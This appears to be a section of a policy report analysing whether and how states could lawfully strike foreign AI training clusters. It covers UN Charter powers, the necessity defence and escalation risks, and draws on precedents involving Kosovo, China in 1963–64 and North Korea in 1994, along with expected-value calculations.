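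Governments could also amend the Charter. An amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the UN's members (129 of 193), including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and then binds even those that opposed it. The 120 countries of the Non-Aligned Movement could therefore easily block one.

### What the Security Council could do

Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Security Council can act once it finds a "threat to the peace," which need not involve an armed attack, an enemy or a broken law. In 2014 it found that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was such a threat. It could find the same of a reckless AI project whose owner meant no harm.

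Once it has found such a threat, the Council has several powers:

| Article of the Charter | Power | How the Council might use it on a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Provisional measures | Order the owner to pause training while inspectors visit |
| 41 | Measures without force | Require every state to stop selling chips to the owner |
| 42 | Force | Authorize members to disable the cluster |

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, so it could impose some of the AI treaty's rules on states that had never signed. In 2004 Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. India was among the governments that objected to the Council's fifteen members legislating for all other states. But Resolution 1540 limits what private groups can get, while a resolution on clusters would also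 have to restrain governments.

In July 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't prohibit. A similar order could turn a non-party's lawful training run into a breach of the Charter, and so allow countermeasures that members could not otherwise justify. The order would not by itself permit force. The Council would need to use Article 42 to do that, usually by authorizing states to use "all necessary means," as it did against Iraq in 1990.

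Russia and China would probably want any Security Council resolution on a cluster to name the site, limit the means and expire on a fixed date. They abstained in 2011 when the Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya, and later complained that NATO had gone beyond this by helping to overthrow the government. Repeating Article XII's ban on regime change in the resolution would help to reassure them.

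The Council can act quickly. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, although it took almost four months to authorize force. A similar delay would be far too long for a large cluster if members waited until training began. The Council could save time by passing a resolution in advance that required all states to declare large clusters and admit inspectors. In an emergency, it would then only have to decide whether to authorize force.

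The main obstacle is the veto. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. A permanent member may veto enforcement against itself. Khachatryan gives a recent example of the veto's effect. In March 2026 the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Russia abstaining, to demand that Iran stop attacking its neighbors. The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli attack that had started the war. The United States could have vetoed any resolution that did.

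A coalition led by the United States and China would remove two likely vetoes. Those two have often been on opposite sides of Security Council arguments about force, so their agreement would also make it easier to find nine votes. To protect itself or an ally, Russia, Britain or France could still veto a resolution. But if the cluster was in a small state without a protector on the Council, a US-Chinese proposal would have a good chance of passing, and the coalition would have little excuse for not seeking a vote.

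If the same coalition bombed a cluster without authorization, it would be breaking the law, but either of its leaders could also veto a Security Council resolution condemning the attack. The MIRI drafts include an appeal to the Council among the measures a member should normally try before using force, but they don't require it to wait for an answer or accept a refusal.

If a veto blocked the Council, treaty members could go to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, the Assembly can recommend collective measures, including force in some cases. Lawyers disagree about whether such a recommendation can make an otherwise illegal attack lawful. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to Shany and Cohen, finds the argument that it can plausible. An important resolution needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so treaty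 members would at least have to persuade many countries outside their coalition.

### Necessity as an excuse

Governments sometimes admit they have broken a rule but plead that they had no choice. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for this plea in 2001. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril," and it must not seriously damage another state's essential interests. A state that helped create the danger can't use this plea.

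One of the Commission's examples is surprisingly similar to bombing a machine not intended as a weapon. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker, ran aground off the English coast, outside British waters. After salvage attempts failed, the Royal Air Force bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil. Britain cited extreme danger but made no legal argument, and no government protested. However, the ship was already leaking oil and was not on another country's territory.

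The word "imminent" is also more flexible here than in self-defense. In 1997 the ICJ considered Hungary's claim that environmental dangers had forced it to abandon a dam project agreed with Czechoslovakia. The Court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but it found Hungary's fears too uncertain. Fear of ASI would probably fail for the same reason. For example, members could not call a 10% chance of catastrophe inevitable, even if they considered it intolerable.

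More fundamentally, the Commission's rules don't allow necessity to excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. Some lawyers argue that the peremptory norm against force covers only aggression, so necessity might still excuse a smaller use of force. But an airstrike on a major data center would be hard to describe as small. The United States and China might also have trouble showing that they had not contributed to the danger, since their companies developed much of the technology.

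### "Illegal but legitimate"

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its persecution of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The Security Council did not authorize the campaign, and Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution to do so. A Russian draft resolution to condemn the bombing lost by 12 votes to 3. An independent commission later called the intervention "illegal but legitimate," meaning that NATO broke the law for a good enough reason.

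Shany and Cohen think the mild reactions to the 2026 attack on Iran may show the same attitude. They also see signs of an older idea, the right of self-preservation, under which no law can stop a state from protecting its existence. That right fits the MIRI drafters' reasoning better than Article 51 does, because it depends on what a state stands to lose, not on whether anyone has attacked it. The ICJ came close to this idea in 1996, when it declined to say whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival was at stake, but it was considering only cases of self-defense. Shany and Cohen consider reviving the right of self-preservation dangerous, because any government could abuse it.

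*Aggression, Plain and Simple* rejects both ideas. It points out that the United States and Israel did not ask the Council or the Assembly for support or propose any rule that they would let other states use against them. It also contrasts their broad war aims with the narrow aim that supporters of humanitarian intervention require.

An AI coalition could do better on all these points by asking the Council first, limiting its attack to one cluster, and publishing its evidence. Article XII also applies to members, so the governments that wrote it would have accepted, at least on paper, that others could bomb their clusters for the same reason. The United States and China would risk less than other members by accepting this, because few members would dare to attack their clusters.

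The comparison with Kosovo is weakest on the evidence. By March 1999, refugees and international observers had described killings and expulsions that were already happening. The danger from a cluster would be a prediction that many experts would dispute and nobody could check after a successful strike. The coalition would be asking other governments to trust its judgment about a harm that had never occurred. They would be more likely to trust it if the cluster's owner had refused a request for access from independent inspectors.

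## How could a strike on a cluster lead to a wider war?

A strike on a cluster would be most likely to start a wider war if the target could hit back hard, or had an ally that would. A small, isolated state might not retaliate, as Syria did not in 2007, but a nuclear-armed state would have little reason to hold back. American leaders considered bombing nuclear facilities in China in 1963–64 and in North Korea in 1994, and decided against it both times.

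### Retaliation by the target

A non-party could hurt the coalition with drones, missiles or cyberattacks even if its armed forces were weaker. The coalition members' own data centers would be obvious targets because they are large, easy to find and easy to disable, as Iran showed in the Gulf.

The member would then have to decide whether to strike back. Until that point it could say that it only wanted to disable one project. Once the target had killed some of the member's citizens, the member would also want to destroy missile launchers, airfields and command posts, and the target would have to use its weapons or risk losing them.

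Governments can retaliate in ways that help end the fighting. In June 2025 Iran gave notice before it fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. Nobody died, and a ceasefire began the next day. But this restraint depended on both governments wanting to stop, and they were at war again eight months later.

### An ally joins in

A state may defend an ally that has been struck, even if it doesn't care about AI, because its other allies would stop trusting its promises if it did nothing. Russia and North Korea made such a promise in 2024, when they agreed to give each other military help against an armed invasion.

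Attackers can also misjudge who will fight. In October 1950, as American-led forces advanced through North Korea toward the Chinese border, China warned that it would intervene. American officials thought China was bluffing. Chinese troops entered the war that month, and the war lasted almost three more years.

The protector might also have its own people at or near the site. The Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates has an American tenant and is near an air base that hosts American troops. If a strike on such a site killed engineers or soldiers from the protector state, the protector's government would face great pressure to respond, whatever it thought of the cluster.

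### A limited strike mistaken for a larger one

The target's commanders would detect the missiles or aircraft before they knew where these were going, and might mistake the strike for a nuclear attack, since some missiles and bombers can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Some radars, satellites and communication systems also serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) warns that an attack on them in a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear one. Attackers trying to reach a cluster deep inside a well-defended country might have to disable some of these systems first.

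In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to order a nuclear launch. Norway had announced the flight in advance, but the notice never reached the crews. The alarm ended within minutes, and Russia and the United States were on good terms at the time. A government that already expected an attack on its AI project might be less willing to wait to find out whether an alarm was false.

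### A rush to finish

A strike that left part of a cluster working would give its owner a reason to finish training before the next strike. Suppose an attack destroyed 60,000 of 100,000 H100s halfway through a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The remaining 40,000 chips, if they still had power, would need about 29 days to finish the run instead of the 12 the whole cluster would have needed. The owner could make up the lost time by skipping safety tests.

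A strike that led the cluster's owner to hurry its work on ASI would make the accident that treaty members feared more likely. The threat of a strike could have the same effect, because an owner that expected an attack would also have reason to hurry. The danger is smaller if the first strike destroys nearly all the chips and the owner can't replace them.

### The same excuse in other hands

If a coalition bombed a cluster and called it self-defense, other governments could use the same argument to justify wars they already wanted. When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he claimed self-defense under the UN Charter and complained about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia and the invasion of Iraq. He would probably have invaded without those examples, but they made it easier for him to dismiss Western objections as hypocrisy.

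Other governments could easily copy the justification for striking an AI cluster, because many countries have data centers. A government could bomb its neighbor's main cloud provider and claim to have secret evidence of an ASI project. Strikes like this could start several separate wars, which the coalition would find hard to condemn if it had kept its own evidence secret.

### Three kinds of target

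| | Weak, isolated state | State under a nuclear power's protection | Nuclear-armed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Drones, cyberattacks, perhaps some missiles | Similar, perhaps with the protector's weapons and intelligence | Up to the destruction of members' cities |
| An ally joins in | Unlikely | The main danger | Possible, though the target may not need help |
| Misreading | Serious for the target, but less likely to spread | The protector may think its own forces are next | Could lead to a nuclear launch |
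| Rush to finish | Limited if it can't replace its chips | Stronger if the protector supplies more | Strong, because it can defend what is left |
| Other states copy the strike | Most likely, because the strike would look easy | Less likely | Least likely, because few states could take the risk |

A single strike is least likely to start a war when the target is a weak state. That also makes strikes on weak states the most tempting, so treaty members might carry out several. If each strike had an independent 10% chance of starting a war, ten strikes would have about a 65% chance of starting at least one.

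If the state has a protector, the risk of a wider war would depend largely on what the protector wanted. A nuclear-armed protector might welcome the loss of a reckless client's cluster, provided it could avoid looking weak itself. Treaty members would do better to ask the protector to shut the project down than to guess how it would react to a strike. It could threaten to withdraw its protection, which may be worth more to the client than the cluster.

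A strike on a nuclear-armed non-party could be too dangerous to attempt, but nuclear weapons may also make a strike less necessary. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argue that even a state far ahead in AI could not fully impose its will on a rival that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. Delaney likewise thinks that even ASI would struggle to neutralize a rival's nuclear forces before the rival noticed and acted. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that preventive war over AGI should be unlikely if leaders conclude that AGI wouldn't bring decisive victories.

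If that is right, nuclear-armed members have less to fear from a rival that wants to dominate them with AI. But the threat of retaliation does not protect them against an accident, because an ASI that nobody controlled might not care about it and the ASI's builder would have nothing to gain from the disaster.

### China, 1963–64

Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson use declassified documents to give a detailed account in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

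President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would dominate Asia. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, even though his alliance with China was falling apart. American military planners listed options including sabotage, a blockade, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. Officials also discussed dropping Taiwanese commandos near the nuclear sites.

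Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main case against an attack. He argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, because the United States could answer any nuclear attack with overwhelming force. Bombing would probably delay a Chinese bomb by only a few years, the United States might not know where all the facilities were, and China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.

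In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than launch an unprovoked, unilateral attack on its nuclear sites. They kept open the option of bombing the sites if war with China broke out for another reason, and they again approached the Soviet Union about joint action. The Soviet ambassador showed no interest. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

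American analysts had expected China to test a plutonium bomb, and thought that a plant at Baotou contained the reactor making the plutonium. The bomb turned out to use enriched uranium from another plant, at Lanzhou, which the analysts hadn't thought was ready. An attack on Baotou could have started a war without stopping the test.

China never used its bombs, and within eight years President Richard Nixon visited Beijing. This makes the decision not to strike look wise, but it's only one outcome. The decision also depended on deterrence working once China had the bomb. Treaty members that feared losing control of ASI would not accept the same reasoning, because they would think nobody could deter it.

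### North Korea, 1994

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading spent fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs. William Perry, the US defense secretary, had a plan ready to bomb the site. He and his former assistant Ashton Carter wrote in the Washington Post in 2002 that they had been highly confident of destroying it without spreading radioactive material. But they worried about how North Korea would respond, because its artillery could hit Seoul.

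Don Oberdorfer gives the casualty estimates in his history *The Two Koreas*. In May, American commanders told Perry and then President Clinton that the first 90 days of a war could kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops. These figures left out civilians and North Koreans. General Gary Luck, the American commander in South Korea, thought a full-scale war could kill up to a million people, including 80,000 to 100,000 Americans.

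Clinton pursued UN sanctions instead of bombing, but these were dangerous too, since North Korea had said it would treat them as an act of war. The United States also wanted to send more troops in case North Korea attacked. North Korea had watched the American buildup before the 1991 Gulf War and might have taken reinforcements as a sign that it would be attacked next, so sending them could have started a war.

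On June 16, Clinton and his advisers were discussing the reinforcements when former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, had agreed to freeze the program and let inspectors stay. Under a deal signed in October, North Korea shut down the reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

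The 1994 deal with North Korea stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, far longer than most estimates of how much the June 2025 strikes delayed Iran's program. Critics can fairly say that the United States avoided a war but still ended up with a nuclear-armed North Korea. The threat of force may have helped to produce the deal, but the deal also depended on Kim Il Sung getting an offer he could accept from someone he was willing to accept it from.

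### The 2026 debate over Chinese data centers

In September 2026, Americans and Chinese argued over the idea of striking AI projects, after the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Superpowers and AGI* on August 27. Jacob Stokes, a former White House national security staffer, wrote the paper. He considers how competition between the United States and China would change if AGI were imminent or already existed.

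In the published summary, Stokes advises the US government to rehearse when and how it might step in to keep China from building AGI. The summary does not mention military strikes. He also advises the government to talk to China about AGI, track progress toward it, and prepare to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first. He doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, and does not think it is China's overriding goal.

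*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing, in the body of the study, that a country that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." It also quotes the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." But according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes considers strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

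Yam News, a Taiwanese site, reports that Stokes discussed the study at an online event a week after it came out. He said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to decide whether extreme measures were justified. He advised preparing for a decision and did not call for bombing, but some headlines lost that distinction. WinFuture, a German technology site, ran *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) under a headline that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centers.

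William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it reckless to strike data centers over how China might use them, and warned of war between two nuclear powers. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's state-run Global Times, wrote that Beijing should treat such a strike as a declaration of war. According to Yam News, he wanted China to respond by attacking American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and targets in the United States. He said he hoped this threat would prevent a war.

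中华网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* reprints a calmer commentary from the Chinese news site Guancha. The commentary acknowledges that a think tank does not make American policy, but complains that open discussion of strikes poisons the atmosphere and says that competition in technology is no reason for war. WinFuture also reports that Chinese state media compared the idea to terrorism. These statements came from commentators, not officials, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing would do. But Hu's threat shows that the other side might not see a strike as limited, even if it was meant to be.

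The exercise seems sensible if the players take the Chinese response seriously. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes precedents, RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants handle a simulated national security crisis. Officials could learn from an exercise that they had no plan for the day after a strike, or had assumed that China would not respond. The exercise wouldn't show them how likely China was to respond, because Americans would usually play China.

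### Would a strike save more lives than it risked?

Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and a strike has a 50% chance of stopping it. The strike would save 8 billion × 1% × 50%, or 40 million, lives in expectation. If it also has a 10% chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people, the expected death toll from war is 10 million, so on these figures the member should strike.

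If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the strike saves only 4 million expected lives and the member should hold back. The break-even point is 0.25%. Other changes can also reverse the verdict:

| Change to the original example | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths from war | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 million | 10 million | Strike |
| Chance of catastrophe is 0.1% | 4 million | 10 million | Hold back |
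| Owner rebuilds and finishes in three of every four cases when the strike works | 10 million | 10 million | Neither |
| Negotiation alone has a 40% chance of stopping the project | 8 million | 10 million | Hold back |
| Added 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion | 40 million | 60 million | Hold back |

The row in which the owner rebuilds accounts for the likelihood that a strike would only delay the project. A delay could still be valuable if members used it to reach a deal or make AI safer, but they shouldn't treat it as a permanent halt. The negotiation row counts only the 10 percentage points that the strike adds to what talks could achieve. The nuclear war row uses a 2022 estimate by Lili Xia and colleagues in *Nature Food* that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine.

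No intelligence service could tell a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 0.1% chance. Spies might learn how many chips a cluster has and what its engineers are planning, but nobody has built ASI, so there is no record of how often such projects end in disaster. Even 300 comparable projects would produce about three catastrophes at the higher rate and probably none at the lower, and nobody could continue counting after the first catastrophe. American intelligence analysts use a standard scale of likelihood whose lowest category, "almost no chance," runs from 1% to 5%, so a president would probably hear much the same words in both cases.

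The calculation has another problem when the target is weak. If the worst likely war would kill a million people, as General Luck feared in Korea, a 10% chance of it means 100,000 expected deaths. A strike would then be worthwhile at a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe, and few large AI projects could be shown to pose a smaller risk. People who also count the future generations lost to extinction would support a strike at even lower odds. A rule that allows attacks on such slight suspicion leaves innocent governments no way to be safe, and if members followed it often, deaths from the resulting wars would accumulate.

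Such calculations still show which guesses a decision depends on. If changing one uncertain number by a factor of ten would change the decision, members have a good reason to prefer measures they can reverse.

### Ways to limit escalation

Advance warning can keep bystanders out of a war. In April 2017 the United States warned Russia shortly before firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base where Russian troops were present. No Russians died, and Russia did not strike back. Members could likewise warn a target's protector, especially one with citizens working at the cluster. But the protector might pass the warning to the cluster's owner, who could then copy the model and move some of the chips. A member would have to weigh this loss of effect against the lower risk of war, and a warning would probably be worth giving if the protector had nuclear weapons.

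Limited aims reduce the risk of a wider war only if the target believes them. A member could promise to hit one site, leave the government in place and stop at a stated time. The drafts' ban on regime change and their public statement would support that promise. But a government under attack can't be sure that the first wave is the last. The promise would be easier to believe if the member had not moved an invasion force into the region, but the member would then be less ready for retaliation.

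A hotline lets leaders explain what they are doing and correct false alarms. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A hotline works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The system for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi discussed in September 2026 might help, but a small state outside the treaty would need its own line. Hendrycks and colleagues propose remote data centers and an agreed escalation ladder, which would also reduce misunderstandings if states adopted them before a crisis.

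If rivals acted together, the target would have fewer protectors. A strike that both Washington and Beijing supported would be much less likely to set them against each other. However, rivals seldom fear the same project at the same time. Moscow refused to act against China in 1963 and 1964. In August 1969, after border clashes with China, a Soviet diplomat asked how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites, and Washington signaled its opposition. Joint action could also alarm a nuclear power outside the coalition, which might think the two strongest states had agreed to disarm everyone else.

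The most useful safeguard is probably a way for the target to comply, because it could make the strike unnecessary. The owner could pause training and keep its chips under seal while inspectors traveled to the site. Treaty members could roughly check the pause from outside, since a large cluster gives off much less heat when idle, though this wouldn't rule out work at a hidden site. In return, members would have to promise not to attack during the pause and offer something the government could present at home as a gain. They would need to make the offer early, because an owner with 100,000 chips would finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three weeks.
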